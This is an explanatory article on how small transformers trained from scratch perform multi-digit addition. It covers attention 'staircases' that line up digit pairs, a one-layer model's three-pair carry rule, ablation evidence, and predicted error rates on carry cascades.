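# How small transformers add: digit sums, carries and cascades

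## Column addition, small transformers and how they are taken apart

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network carries out by studying its internal parts as well as its answers. Researchers in this field often start with small networks and simple tasks. Adding two whole numbers is a convenient task because anyone can check the output, the hard cases are easy to list, and schoolchildren learn at least one exact method. The network may have learned a different exact method, or one that works only most of the time.

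Most of the detailed knowledge of how small transformers add comes from three papers. Quirke and Barez (2023) took apart a single-layer network in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. A few months later, Kruthoff (2024) studied networks of one to three layers, mostly two, in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then trained 46 networks, most of them with two or three layers, for *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. By July 2026 they had heavily revised the account given in the first version.

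All these networks are trained from scratch on arithmetic only. Memorization cannot explain their success on long numbers, because there are 10 billion possible five-digit additions and Quirke and Barez trained their network on about 1.8 million of them.

### The task and its notation

The network receives a question as a row of tokens, one for each digit or sign. The question and answer 54321+77779=132100 make 18 tokens, at positions 0 to 17. "Position" always means a token's index in this row. "Place" means units, tens, hundreds and so on, with units as place 0.

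D_n and D'_n are the digits of the first and second numbers at place n, and A_n is the answer digit there. D_n and D'_n together form a digit pair. Let c be the carry from the next lower place, which is either 0 or 1, and always 0 at the units. Then A_n is (D_n + D'_n + c) modulo 10, the last digit of the sum. The carry out of place n is 1 exactly when D_n + D'_n + c is 10 or more.

| Place n | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
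|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_n | | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D'_n | | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Sum of the pair | | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Carry that arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A_n | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The highest answer digit, A_5 here, has no digit pair of its own. It is simply the carry out of the highest pair.

The three works differ slightly in format. Kruthoff mostly uses three-digit numbers whose sum is below 1,000 and numbers the digits from the left, so his digit 0 is place 2. Quirke and colleagues put a plus or minus sign before the answer because some of their networks also subtract.

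### Why the highest digit comes hardest

On paper, people start at the units and move left, so each carry is ready when they need it. A network that writes its answer in the usual order has to start with the leftmost digit. In 555+446=1001, the hundreds and tens pairs each sum to 9, so neither produces a carry by itself. The units pair sums to 11, and its carry raises the tens sum to 10, which raises the hundreds sum to 10 and gives the leading 1. If the 6 were a 4, the answer would be 0999 (with the leading zero that the fixed format requires), so changing only the last digit of the question can change every digit of the answer.

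A cascade is a carry that passes through one or more consecutive digit pairs that sum to 9. In 555+446, the carry passes through two such pairs. One way around the difficulty is to write numbers lowest digit first, and Quirke and colleagues mention other researchers who reached near-perfect accuracy with this format. The three works considered here keep the ordinary order, so the network has to learn some way of working out the carries.

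How often does this matter? If all digits are equally likely, a digit pair has 100 equally likely forms. A sum s from 0 to 9 arises in s + 1 ways, and a sum from 10 to 18 in 19 − s ways. That gives three cases:

- 45 pairs sum to 8 or less. They never send on a carry, because even with an arriving 1 they reach only 9.
- 45 pairs sum to 10 or more. They always send on a carry.
- 10 pairs sum to exactly 9. They send on a carry if one arrives and otherwise do not.

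So the carry out of a place depends on the pair k places lower, if there is one, with probability 0.1^k, which is 0.1 for one place lower and 0.01 for two. In five-digit addition, the first answer digit depends on the units pair only when the four higher pairs all sum to 9. That happens in one question out of 10,000, or a million of the 10 billion possible questions.

A network can therefore get most digits right with a shortcut. Suppose it computed A_n from the pair at place n and the pair just below, and treated a sum of 9 in the lower pair as no carry. In the middle of a long number, it would get the digit wrong about 5% of the time. If it also used the next pair down, the error would fall to about 0.5%. So high accuracy on random questions is weak evidence that a network adds exactly, and training on random questions does little to make it add exactly. Quirke and Barez deliberately add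 extra cascades to the training data, as does the later three-author work.

The sums in Kruthoff's data stay below 1,000, so the hundreds digits never produce a carry. This restriction also lowers the share of questions in which a carry reaches the hundreds column from 49.5% to about 44.5%.

### The parts of the network

An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in Kruthoff's networks). The network also receives information about each token's position. The vector at each position starts a running total called the residual stream. Every later component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Apart from some rescaling, the final vector at a position is the embedding plus everything the components added there.

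Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that do the adding, and the only part of a transformer that can move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it may read, uses them to average transformed copies of those positions' vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream. Column addition needs this step because the model has to combine D_n and D'_n, which are six positions apart in a five-digit question.

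An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In Kruthoff's networks, the non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP can combine facts that attention has already brought to one position, but it has no access to other positions.

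A layer consists of several attention heads side by side, followed by an MLP. Heads in the second layer can use the first layer's output, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can perform in sequence in a single pass. An unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every possible token, and the network outputs the token with the highest score.

The two Quirke works use decoders, the design of most language models. In a decoder, each position can read only itself and earlier positions, and the network produces one answer digit at a time. In the 18-token example, the last question digit, D'_0, completes the units pair at position 10. The network has to output A_5 just one token later, at the equals sign in position 11. The highest pair is complete at position 6, so a decoder could begin some of its work well before the question ends.

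Kruthoff mainly studies encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. He ends each question with three equals signs and reads one answer digit from each in a single pass, so the order of writing no longer matters. Carries must still move from place to place within two layers, because the encoder has no later passes.

### How researchers take the network apart

The natural first step is to look at an attention map, which shows how much weight a head gives each position. As Quirke and Barez remark about their own maps, this does not show what the head calculates from the digits it attends to, or how several heads combine. To find that out, they and the others intervene on the model and measure the vectors themselves. The usual unit of study is a node, meaning one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position.

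In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a node's output with zero, with its average over many questions, or with its value on some other question, and records which answers become wrong. If only digit A_3 becomes wrong, the node contributes to A_3, though the test does not show what it contributes. If no answers become wrong, the result is harder to interpret, because another node may do the same computation. For this reason, Quirke and colleagues' maps, built by ablating one node at a time, missed attention heads that mattered only as a group.

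Activation patching tests a more specific claim, that a particular node's output affects the carry. A researcher runs the network on 555+444 and 555+446, copies the node's output from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first answer digit changes from 0 to 1. As a control, the researcher can copy the same node's output from 555+443, where the units don't produce a carry either. The first digit should then stay at 0. Even if both tests come out as expected, they don't show whether the node computes the carry or passes on what an earlier node computed. Path patching, a refinement, changes only what one chosen node passes to another, which helps trace how the carry information moves through the network.

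Principal component analysis (PCA) examines a network's internal outputs without changing them. The researcher collects a node's output vectors over many questions, finds the directions in which they vary most, and plots the questions along the first two. Kruthoff did this with 20,000 random sums. If questions with a carry and questions without one fall into separate clusters, the network represents the difference at that point, but the plot does not show that any later component uses it. In some of Kruthoff's networks, the relevant direction was not among the first two. The clusters can also be ambiguous. Quirke and colleagues could not tell from one head's plot whether its output took two values or three.

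A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the network's internal vectors to predict some fact, such as whether a carry arrives at the hundreds. Researchers can compare probes at different layers and positions to find where the fact first becomes readable. As with PCA, the information a probe finds may have no effect on the answer. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because the network may hold it in a form that a linear classifier picks up poorly. Quirke and colleagues report this difficulty with carries in their longest numbers.

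They also rate their own tools, reporting medium-to-high confidence in ablation and activation patching and medium confidence in PCA and probes. That seems about right, because an intervention at least shows that something in the answer depends on the node, while a cluster or a probe needs an accompanying intervention before it is evidence of how the network adds.

### Earlier work, and a different kind of addition

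The best-known account of a transformer that adds is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), which studies modular addition rather than column addition. In modular addition, the result wraps round to zero on reaching a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face. Each number in the study is a single token, so there are no digits to line up and no carries. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers through sines and cosines and uses trigonometric identities to add them as rotations about a circle. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the rotation also handles the wrapping.

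Part of column addition does have this form. The sum of one digit pair modulo 10 is a small modular addition, and a network could in principle compute it by rotation. But the rotation discards whether the pair produces a carry, which is necessary for computing the next digit. Both 2+3 and 7+8 end at 5 on a circle of ten, but only 7+8 produces a carry. The result for modular addition does not explain where the network keeps this information or how it reaches the next place, so an account of column addition has to explain both.

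The work on multi-digit addition grew out of an observation about loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In Quirke and Barez, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had plotted loss separately for each answer digit of five-digit addition and found that each digit had a distinct curve. They offered this as one example of a more general claim, that a network consists of many circuits, or groups of components that together perform one job, but they did not identify the circuits for addition. Separate curves suggest that each digit has its own machinery, but shared machinery could also produce them if some digits are easier than others. Quirke and Barez set out to locate the components.

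## How attention heads line up digits of the same place

Before a network can add D_n and D'_n, an attention head has to bring them together at one position, because no other component can. The head must select the right two of the ten digits by their positions, because their values change with every question.

### How a head selects a digit pair

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. When position i reads position j, the score is

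s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where q_i is the query at i, k_j is the key at j, and d is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

The head then averages the values using these weights, which add up to 1. The query and key matrices together form what researchers call the QK circuit. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer on a related arithmetic task, describes this circuit as the part of the head that determines where information goes.

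The vector at each position encodes both its position and its token, so training can find matrices that give high scores to particular combinations of positions. Suppose position 13 gives a score of M to two digits and zero to the other 12 positions it can read. Each of the two digits then gets a weight of e^M / (2e^M + 12), which is 28% for M = 2, 48% for M = 5, and approaches one half as M grows. Cho, Cha and colleagues built such a head by hand in *Position Coupling* (2024). It uses position information in the queries and keys to find the two digits and writes their sum without any carry, while a second head handles carries. Their construction proves that one head is enough to find the digits and write this sum, though a trained network may do it differently.

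In a fixed format, a head can line up the digits by always reading the same distances back. At position 13, the digits D_3 and D'_3 are 12 and 6 positions back. At position 14, the next pair, D_2 and D'_2, is at the same distances, so the head moves through the digit pairs from left to right. On an attention map, with a row for each reading position and a column for each position it reads, the weights form diagonal steps, called the staircase pattern.

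The rule works because leading zeros keep all the numbers the same length. If the lengths vary, so do the distances, and the network has to work out the place of each digit. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues argue in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) that this is harder than the addition itself. They found that standard transformers struggled with multi-digit addition even when trained on several million examples with the lowest digit first. To address this, they gave all digits of the same place the same position embedding, so the network no longer had to work out which digits belong together.

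### What the head writes

Let u(x) be the vector that the head writes when it puts all its weight on the digit x. With half the weight on each digit, the output is

½ u(D_n) + ½ u(D'_n) + p

where p is whatever position information comes along with the digits. It is the same for every question, so it can be ignored here. For 2+7 the rest of the output is ½ u(2) + ½ u(7), and for 7+2 it is ½ u(7) + ½ u(2), which is the same vector. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the two outputs would differ by 0.2 (u(2) − u(7)), and later components would have to treat them as equivalent.

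Equal weights reduce the 100 possible digit pairs to 55 different vectors, but there are only 19 possible sums. For example, the vectors for 2+1 and 3+0 are ½ u(2) + ½ u(1) and ½ u(3) + ½ u(0), which are the same only if u(2) + u(1) equals u(3) + u(0). That would be true if the ten digit vectors were evenly spaced along a line, but the attention mechanism doesn't ensure this. Kruthoff therefore calls this kind of addition naive and notes that the rest of the model has to correct for it.

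### The double staircase in a one-layer decoder

In the one-layer network of Quirke and Barez, the useful reading starts at the equals sign. From there, each of the three heads moves one digit pair to the right with every new token. Because each head reads a digit from both numbers, the map shows two parallel sets of steps, which Quirke and Barez call a "double staircase". The heads are also one token apart, so that at a given position they read three adjacent digit pairs. Here are two positions from 54321+77779=132100, with the heads labelled by how far to the right they read:

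| Position | Leading head | Middle head | Trailing head | Digit produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 and 7 | 3 and 7 | 4 and 7 | A_3 = 2 |
| 14 | 1 and 9 | 2 and 7 | 3 and 7 | A_2 = 1 |

The leading head attends to the tens pair, 2 and 7, first, and the middle head attends to it one token later. The trailing head attends to it at position 15, where the network produces A_1. Roughly, the trailing head supplies the base add and the other two supply information about carries.

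Quirke and Barez write that the network had the opportunity to begin its calculations before the equals sign. But a one-layer network doesn't really have that opportunity, because its heads read only the embeddings. If the MLP worked out 4+7 at position 7, where D'_3 arrives, no later head could move the result to position 13. So the heads have to collect the digits at the position that produces the answer digit.

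The same pattern appears in networks trained under different conditions. Quirke and Barez trained a second network with a different random seed and optimizer, and made it write a plus sign before the answer. Each head again read one digit pair at a time, starting one token later, just in time for the first digit of the answer. Networks for 10-digit and 15-digit addition also have the double staircase, with steps three blocks wide as before. Each position in the 15-digit network therefore receives only three of the 15 digit pairs and can't detect a carry that starts further to the right. The final losses were 0.011 for 10 digits and 0.031 for 15, compared with 0.009 for five.

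Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some independent confirmation in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. They trained a one-layer decoder on five-digit addition and found heads that read the digits from left to right. They report that each head concentrates on only three adjacent digits, and they attribute the network's trouble with cascades to this. Their training questions were purely random, so the staircase does not depend on the extra cascades that Quirke and Barez added to their data.

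### Two, three and four heads

The division among three heads is neat partly because Quirke and Barez selected for it. They could train the network successfully with two, three or four heads, and they chose three because it gave the clearest map. Qiu and colleagues chose their number of heads for the same reason.

| Heads | Attention pattern | Quirke and Barez's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One head reads several digit pairs at once | The network packs several tasks into one head |
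| 3 | Three separate staircases | Each head has its own task |
| 4 | Two of the four staircases overlap perfectly | Two heads split one task |

With three heads, ablating any one of them raises the loss. More surprisingly, ablating one of the two overlapping heads in the four-head network also raises the loss, so the second head is not simply redundant. The outputs of all heads in a layer add up in the residual stream, so two heads can each supply part of a vector that a single head supplies in another network. Quirke and colleagues later found that two heads at the same position also share some tasks in their accurate models, and that the head that does a given task varies from model to model.

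When Quirke and colleagues went from three heads to four or five in a single layer, the loss did not fall, even though five heads could in principle read all five digit pairs of a five-digit question at once and so handle every possible cascade. The extra heads may have read pairs that other heads were already reading, as in the four-head network above, or the single MLP may have been unable to use more pairs. Two layers with two heads each did not help either. The smallest network that reduced the loss significantly had two layers and three heads.

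### The staircase can appear suddenly

Kruthoff's one-layer encoders have two heads and add three-digit numbers. The three equals signs are at positions 7, 8 and 9, and each has to attend to the digits 7 and 3 positions before it. The heads don't do this early in training. Then the staircase pattern suddenly forms for the tens and units, the loss drops and the accuracy jumps. The change can come at different times in the two heads, and it occurred in all six networks that Kruthoff trained from different random starting points. The one-layer networks still make some addition errors after the change. In larger networks, the change comes very early in training.

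Kruthoff attributes the jump to the change in attention. The timing fits, but from the timing alone we can't rule out that some other change in the network caused both. He stresses that the jump is not grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns to handle new ones.

Better evidence comes from a related task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. They measured what share of the attention went to the numbers that each answer needs. This share rose gradually while the loss was still almost flat, and the sudden drop in loss came later. They then interfered with the training:

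- Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network learn faster.
- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau longer.
- Starting with finished attention and embedding weights, and training only the rest, removed the plateau.
- Starting with a finished MLP left the plateau in place.

So on this task, learning where to read is the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu also trained networks to add numbers of up to four digits, with the answer written lowest digit first, but did not carry out these interventions on them. Those networks also plateaued, getting only the highest answer digit right, and then suddenly improved. Learning to line up the digits is probably the bottleneck there too.

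The gradual progress Gopalani and Hu describe may be compatible with the sudden change Kruthoff describes. Gopalani and Hu mostly used a simplified form of attention without the softmax. With a softmax, a steady rise in the scores can produce a steep rise in the weights. In the earlier example with 14 readable positions, each of the two digits has a weight of 7% when M = 0 and 28% when M = 2. A pattern could therefore build up in the scores for a while before a staircase is visible on the map.

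### Attention copies and the skip connection adds

In Kruthoff's two-layer encoders, the first layer lines up digits in an additional way. The position of D_n reads D'_n, and the position of D'_n reads D_n. Here the head has only one digit to fetch, so there is nothing for it to average, and Kruthoff describes the attention itself as a copier. The addition takes place when the copy enters the residual stream, which still contains the digit that was already there. The path that takes this digit past the attention heads unchanged is called the skip connection. If e(x) is the embedding of the digit x, the position of D_n now holds roughly

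e(D_n) + u(D'_n)

This sum is not automatically the same for 2+7 and 7+2. It is e(2) + u(7) for the first and e(7) + u(2) for the second, and these are equal only if the head copies both digits in a suitable way. Like the average, it also differs between 2+1 and 3+0.

Kruthoff tested the role of the skip connection by removing the information in it. Accuracy, averaged over six networks, fell from perfect to 0.13 ± 0.1. Kruthoff generally scores each answer digit separately, and on that measure guessing would give about 0.1, so the networks did little better than chance. They clearly need the skip connection. However, the test removes everything that later components receive through it, so accuracy might collapse even if the addition took place elsewhere. The stronger reason to accept Kruthoff's account is that a head that reads only the partner digit can't form a sum without the digit at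 its own position.

Kruthoff's decoders do the same, except that the causal mask lets them read only backwards, so D_n can't read D'_n. The first-layer staircase runs in one direction, with each digit of the second number reading its partner in the first, and the skip connection adds the two. In the second layer, the positions that produce the answer collect these results, along with information from lower places that one head (the decision head) uses for the carry. This second staircase is shifted by one token because a decoder produces each answer digit at the position before the one where that digit appears.

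The second layer makes this arrangement possible because it can fetch a sum that the first layer formed at D'_n, whereas the one-layer decoder of Quirke and Barez has to fetch the digits themselves.

### Reading a digit and computing with it

Some networks add correctly without a visible staircase in their attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues trained two transformers on two-digit addition, each with four layers and one head per layer. One was standard, while the other had gates that could completely shut off individual attention links and a training penalty on the expected number of open gates. Both predicted the sums correctly. The standard network spread its attention over so many tokens that Draye and colleagues considered its method extremely difficult to work out. In the sparse network, each answer digit attended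 to the corresponding question digits in the first layer, and the second layer read the carry only in questions that needed one.

The sparse addition network shows that a tidy alignment of digits is sufficient for two-digit sums, but the standard network may well use another method. When Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the sparsity penalty led the model to reorganize its computation. Only about 40–50% of the most important heads on two language tasks were the same as before. Individual attention links overlapped by about 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

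Even a perfect staircase in the attention map shows only where a head reads. What the head writes depends on its value and output matrices, which the map doesn't show. Two heads with identical maps could write different information about 2 and 7. One might write a vector that helps identify the final 9, while the other might write only that the pair doesn't produce a carry by itself.

In the addition networks, a head's attention pattern doesn't always show what the head does. The three heads of Quirke and Barez have the same staircase pattern at different offsets, yet ablating one of them ruins the base add and ablating either of the others barely affects it. In the networks of Gopalani and Hu, the answer digits attend to the digits they need and, more weakly, to the preceding ones. The weaker attention might supply the carry, but we can't tell from the attention map alone. For this reason,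 when Quirke and colleagues search for the node that does a particular task, they first look for nodes that attend to the right digits, then also require that ablating the node has the expected effect on the answer.

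## How a one-layer model computes each answer digit

When the one-layer network of Quirke and Barez produces A_n, its trailing head reads the digit pair at place n, its middle head reads the pair at place n − 1, and its leading head reads the pair at place n − 2. These three pairs supply nearly all the information about the question that reaches this position, and a single MLP turns that information into a digit.

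### The subtasks of addition

Quirke and Barez begin with the arithmetic. They list what any correct method of addition has to work out, starting with three facts about a single digit pair:

- Base add is the last digit of the pair's sum, (D_n + D'_n) modulo 10. For 6 and 8 it is 4.
- Make carry is true when the pair sums to 10 or more.
- Sum-is-nine is true when the pair sums to exactly 9. The paper's text has 0 here instead of 9, but this is a misprint, since the pseudocode in the appendix tests for 9.

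Two compound tasks combine these facts across neighbouring pairs. "Use carry" adds 1 to the base add at place n when the pair at place n − 1 makes a carry. "Use sum 9" adds 1 when the pair at place n − 1 sums to 9 and the pair at place n − 2 makes a carry. "Use sum 9" is the hardest of the five tasks because it depends on three pairs.

The training curves give this list some support. For A_1, A_2 and A_3, the loss falls faster on cases that need only base add than on cases that also need use carry, which makes sense if use carry builds on base add.

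### The rule for one digit

According to Quirke and Barez, the network computes

A_n = (D_n + D'_n + c) modulo 10

where c is 1 in two cases: the pair at place n − 1 sums to 10 or more, or it sums to 9 and the pair at place n − 2 sums to 10 or more. Otherwise c is 0. This differs from exact column addition only in c, which ignores everything to the right of place n − 2.

Take A_3 in 24567+13481=38048. The pair at place 3 is 4 and 3, so the base add is 7. The next pair to the right, 5 and 4, sums to 9, so it passes on a carry if it receives one. The pair below that, 6 and 8, makes a carry. So c is 1 and A_3 is 8. The other digits follow in the same way:

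| Answer digit | Base add | Sum of pair n − 1 | Sum of pair n − 2 | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_4 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| A_3 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| A_2 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A_1 | 4 | 8 | none | 0 | 4 |
| A_0 | 8 | none | none | 0 | 8 |

A_5 is 0 because the pair at place 4 sums to only 3.

The pseudocode doesn't save any results from one answer digit to the next. The network computes the carry from 6 + 8 to get A_3, then has to compute it again one token later for A_2, because its heads read only the embeddings.

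### Ten values, three values and two values

Quirke and Barez assign one part of the rule to each head. For A_3 in the example above, the assignment is:

| Head | Digits it reads | What it supplies | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing | 4 and 3 | Base add | 10 |
| Middle | 5 and 4 | Carry, nine or neither | 3 |
| Leading | 6 and 8 | Carry or no carry | 2 |

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez claim that the MLP acts as a lookup table with these as its keys. The key "7, nine, carry" gives the digit 8, and "7, nine, no carry" gives 7. They assert, without giving a calculation, that the MLP is large enough to store all the entries without interference. They write that they have not proven the lookup claim experimentally, and they leave a detailed ablation study of the MLP to future work.

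The lookup table is therefore one of several hypotheses that would fit the same behaviour. The middle and leading heads together have six possible combinations of values. Three mean that a carry arrives and three mean that it doesn't, so the 60 keys reduce to 20 different cases. An MLP that merged the carry information and then added 0 or 1 would give the same answers as one that had memorized 60 separate entries. Telling them apart would require looking at what the MLP's hidden units respond to.

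The heads probably do less than the table suggests. A head that puts equal, fixed weights on two digits writes ½ u(D_n) + ½ u(D'_n). Suppose it wrote one vector for every pair without a carry and another for every pair with one. None of the pairs 0+0, 0+1, and so on up to 0+9 makes a carry, so all ten would have to give the same vector. Then u(0) to u(9) would all be equal, and the head would write that same vector even for 9+9, which does make a carry. So a head with fixed weights can't reduce a digit pair to "carry" or "no carry", and the MLP has to work this out from the head's output. A head could do more of this computation if its weights depended on the digits as well as their positions, but Quirke and Barez don't report whether they do. If the weights are fixed, the MLP receives up to 55 different vectors from each head and has to sort them into ten, three or two cases.

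### The top two digits

The rule describes the middle digits, which are A_3 and A_2 in five-digit addition and 12 of the 16 answer digits in 15-digit addition. The last two digits, A_1 and A_0, follow a shortened version because they have fewer pairs below them. Quirke and Barez think the network uses a better method for the top two digits, A_5 and A_4, but they did not identify it.

Their reason is that the loss on A_4 starts lower than the loss on A_3, A_2 and A_1 and stays lower throughout training. The same happens with other random seeds and with 10 or 15 digits. They attribute part of the difference to A_4 having no cascades. That can't be right in general, because in 04445+05555=010000 the digit A_4 is 1 only because a carry runs through three nines.

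They also observe that all three heads are active at the equals sign, although the rule would need only two. They assume that the network uses this spare capacity for both A_5 and A_4. This is plausible for A_5, which the network produces at the equals sign. A_4 comes one token later, and in a one-layer network only the written digit A_5 can pass from the equals sign to that token. This digit helps when the top pair sums to 9, because A_5 = 1 then means that a carry arrived and A_4 must be 0. But the top pair sums to 9 in only a tenth of random questions, so this is at best a partial explanation.

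### What the ablations support

Quirke and Barez tested their account mainly by ablation. In one experiment they overwrote the network's final vector at one position at a time and measured the loss. (They used the average vector according to the main text, and zero according to the appendix.) For positions 0 to 10 and position 17 the loss was 0.070, below their chosen threshold of 0.08. For positions 11 to 16 it ranged from 0.32 to 1.18, so only these six of the 18 positions matter.

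In a second experiment they ablated all three heads at one position and looked at which digits became wrong. They used more than 100 questions written by hand and 64 random ones. Ablating the heads at position 13 made A_3 the only wrong digit in 85 questions, and the next most common error pattern occurred five times. The other five positions gave similar results. Each position mainly affects one answer digit, and the network computes that digit there, one step before it appears in the sequence.

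These results are weaker evidence than they seem. A one-layer decoder's computation at one position can directly affect only the next token, so overwriting positions 0 to 10 could not have changed the answer, however the network adds. The loss of 0.070 is probably the network's ordinary loss on those questions.

Ablating a single head is more informative, because the architecture does not determine what each head contributes. On questions that need only base add, ablating one of the heads raised the loss from about 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it to 0.08. A loss of 3.7 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% for the correct digit, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten digits. Without this head, the network therefore often gave a wrong digit high probability.

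The appendix reports different losses for this experiment, 4.7 for the crucial head and 0.016 and 0.062 for the other two. The main text calls the crucial head the third, while the appendix, which counts from 0, labels it head 1. The main text may number the heads by the order in which they reach a digit pair, which would make the trailing head the third, but that would not explain the different losses. In both versions, base add depends on one head and hardly at all on the others.

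Since none of these questions involves a carry, the experiment can't show what the other two heads do. For those heads, Quirke and Barez report only that ablating the middle head does less damage than ablating the trailing head, and that ablating the leading head does little. We would expect this order if their account is right, because on random questions the base add matters for every digit, the pair at place n − 1 determines the carry nine times out of ten, and the pair at place n − 2 matters only in the remaining tenth. But many other accounts would predict the same order, including some in which the heads supply the plain digits and the MLP does the rest.

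Qiu and colleagues ran the fuller test on a related task. They trained a one-layer network with three heads to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit, writing the answer lowest digit first. The subtasks are multiplying two digits, using a carry, and using a carry that continues through another place. Each head was crucial for a different subtask. Ablating it raised the loss on that subtask to between 5.6 and 7.8, while ablating either of the other heads left the loss at 1.3 or below. This makes a three-way division of work among heads more plausible for addition, but they did not report the same test for it.

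### Loss figures that do not fit

The appendix of Quirke and Barez also contains two tables of final training loss that are hard to reconcile with their account. The first lists loss by question type: 0.021 for base add, 0.001 for make carry and less than 0.001 for use sum 9, so the hardest type has the lowest loss. The second lists loss by answer digit, and the loss is higher for A_1 (0.046) than for A_3 (0.003), although A_1 depends on only two digit pairs and never on a cascade.

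Quirke and Barez say that the three question types differ so much in frequency that the losses by type are not very informative. Their example of use sum 9, 17811+22222=040033, also has a carry through a single nine, which the rule handles correctly.

The number of questions used to compute the tables may matter more. On random questions, the two pairs below A_3 both sum to 9 in one case out of 100. A network that reads only three pairs then has to guess whether a carry arrives, with an average loss of about 0.69. That alone would bring the average loss on A_3 to about 0.007, and the extra cascades in the training data should push it higher. The tabulated 0.003 is lower, which suggests that the sample happened to contain few such cases. Each training step used 64 questions, so the tables may well describe a single batch. In such a batch, one question where the network gave the correct A_1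 a probability of 5% would be enough to produce an average loss of 0.046. If the tables do describe a single batch, they are not evidence for or against the rule.

### The same method in other networks

Quirke and Barez also ran ablations on their second network to see whether the method was specific to one training run. Six positions matter again, 12 to 17, which is one token later than before because this network writes a plus sign first. They report that it uses base add, make carry and sum-is-nine in the same way as the original network, and that it also handles a carry through one nine but not longer cascades.

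The most useful result is a map of which heads matter for which digit. Three heads matter for each of A_5, A_4, A_3 and A_2, two for A_1, and one for A_0. The rule predicts this pattern for the lower digits, since A_1 has only one pair below it and A_0 has none. The single head for A_0 must do the base add, because the units digit needs nothing else. This pattern is better evidence for the rule than the ablations of whole positions, because the network could have used all three heads for every digit. An automated search also found nodes for base add, make carry and use sum 9, though it could not identify the purpose of every node.

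In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues described the same subtasks in their own one-layer decoder and wrote a formula for calculating an answer digit from three digit pairs. The formula is the same as the rule above if it uses whole-number division and ends with a modulo 10, which the printed version omits. The loss on base add fell fastest in their network too, and the loss on carries that run through a further place was much noisier than the rest. Their loss curves and attention maps for addition confirm that such networks read three neighbouring pairs and that some cases are harder than others, but they don't independently show what the heads compute.

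### Where the rule breaks

The rule correctly handles a carry that passes through a single pair summing to 9. In 45+55=100, the tens pair sums to 9 and the units pair makes a carry, and the rule uses both pairs to compute the hundreds digit. In 445+555=1000, the hundreds and tens pairs both sum to 9, and the carry comes from the units. To get the thousands digit right, the network would have to read a third lower pair. The rule uses only the hundreds and tens pairs, so it sets c to 0 and gives 0000.

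A cascade through two nines makes one digit wrong, a cascade through three makes two wrong, and so on. For 99999+00001, where the carry runs through four nines, the rule gives 099000 instead of 100000. The three lowest digits are correct because none of them depends on a carry that has passed through more than one nine.

Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed that the loss is high on such questions. They suggest that the network is too small to handle both common and rare carries accurately, so it handles the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. But if the heads never pass a third lower pair to the MLP, training the MLP further could not remove these errors.

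### How often it should fail

None of these papers derives a failure rate from the rule, but the arithmetic is short. The rule fails when one pair makes a carry and the next two pairs to the left both sum to 9. On random questions the probability of this is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 for any given starting place. In five-digit addition the carry can start at the units, the tens or the hundreds. No question can contain two of these patterns, because some pair would have to sum to 9 and make a carry at the same time. The expected failure rate is therefore

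3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%

Longer numbers have more places where such a pattern can start, so by the same reasoning the rate would be about 3.6% for 10 digits and 5.7% for 15.

*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) reports that a later five-digit network with one layer and three heads made 12,621 errors per million questions, or 1.26%. This is close to the 1.35% that the rule predicts. But on a million questions, chance would move the result by only about 0.02 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap, so the rule can't be an exact description of this network.

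The top digit could account for the gap. A_5 has no pair of its own, which leaves one head free to read the pair at place 2. If the network made full use of that pair, it would get A_5 right even after a cascade through two nines, and the failure rate would drop to 0.9%. The measured rate lies between 0.9% and 1.35%, which is consistent with the network getting A_5 right in only some of these cases.

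The comparison assumes random test questions, but Quirke and colleagues do not state how they drew them. They added extra cascades to the training questions. If they had also added them to the test questions, a network that followed the rule should have failed more than 1.35% of the time, so the result suggests that the test questions were at least close to random.

### One lower pair or two?

Quirke and colleagues have described the one-layer network in two ways. In the 2025 version, they write that it could cascade a carry across two digits but not three. In the version current in July 2026, they write that it uses only base add and make carry. By their account, it therefore answers 555+446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

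A network would give that answer if it looked back only one pair and ignored nines. It would get the tens digit right, because the units pair makes a carry, but leave the hundreds digit at 9, because the tens pair makes no carry by itself. A network that looked back two pairs would also get the hundreds digit right and answer 0001.

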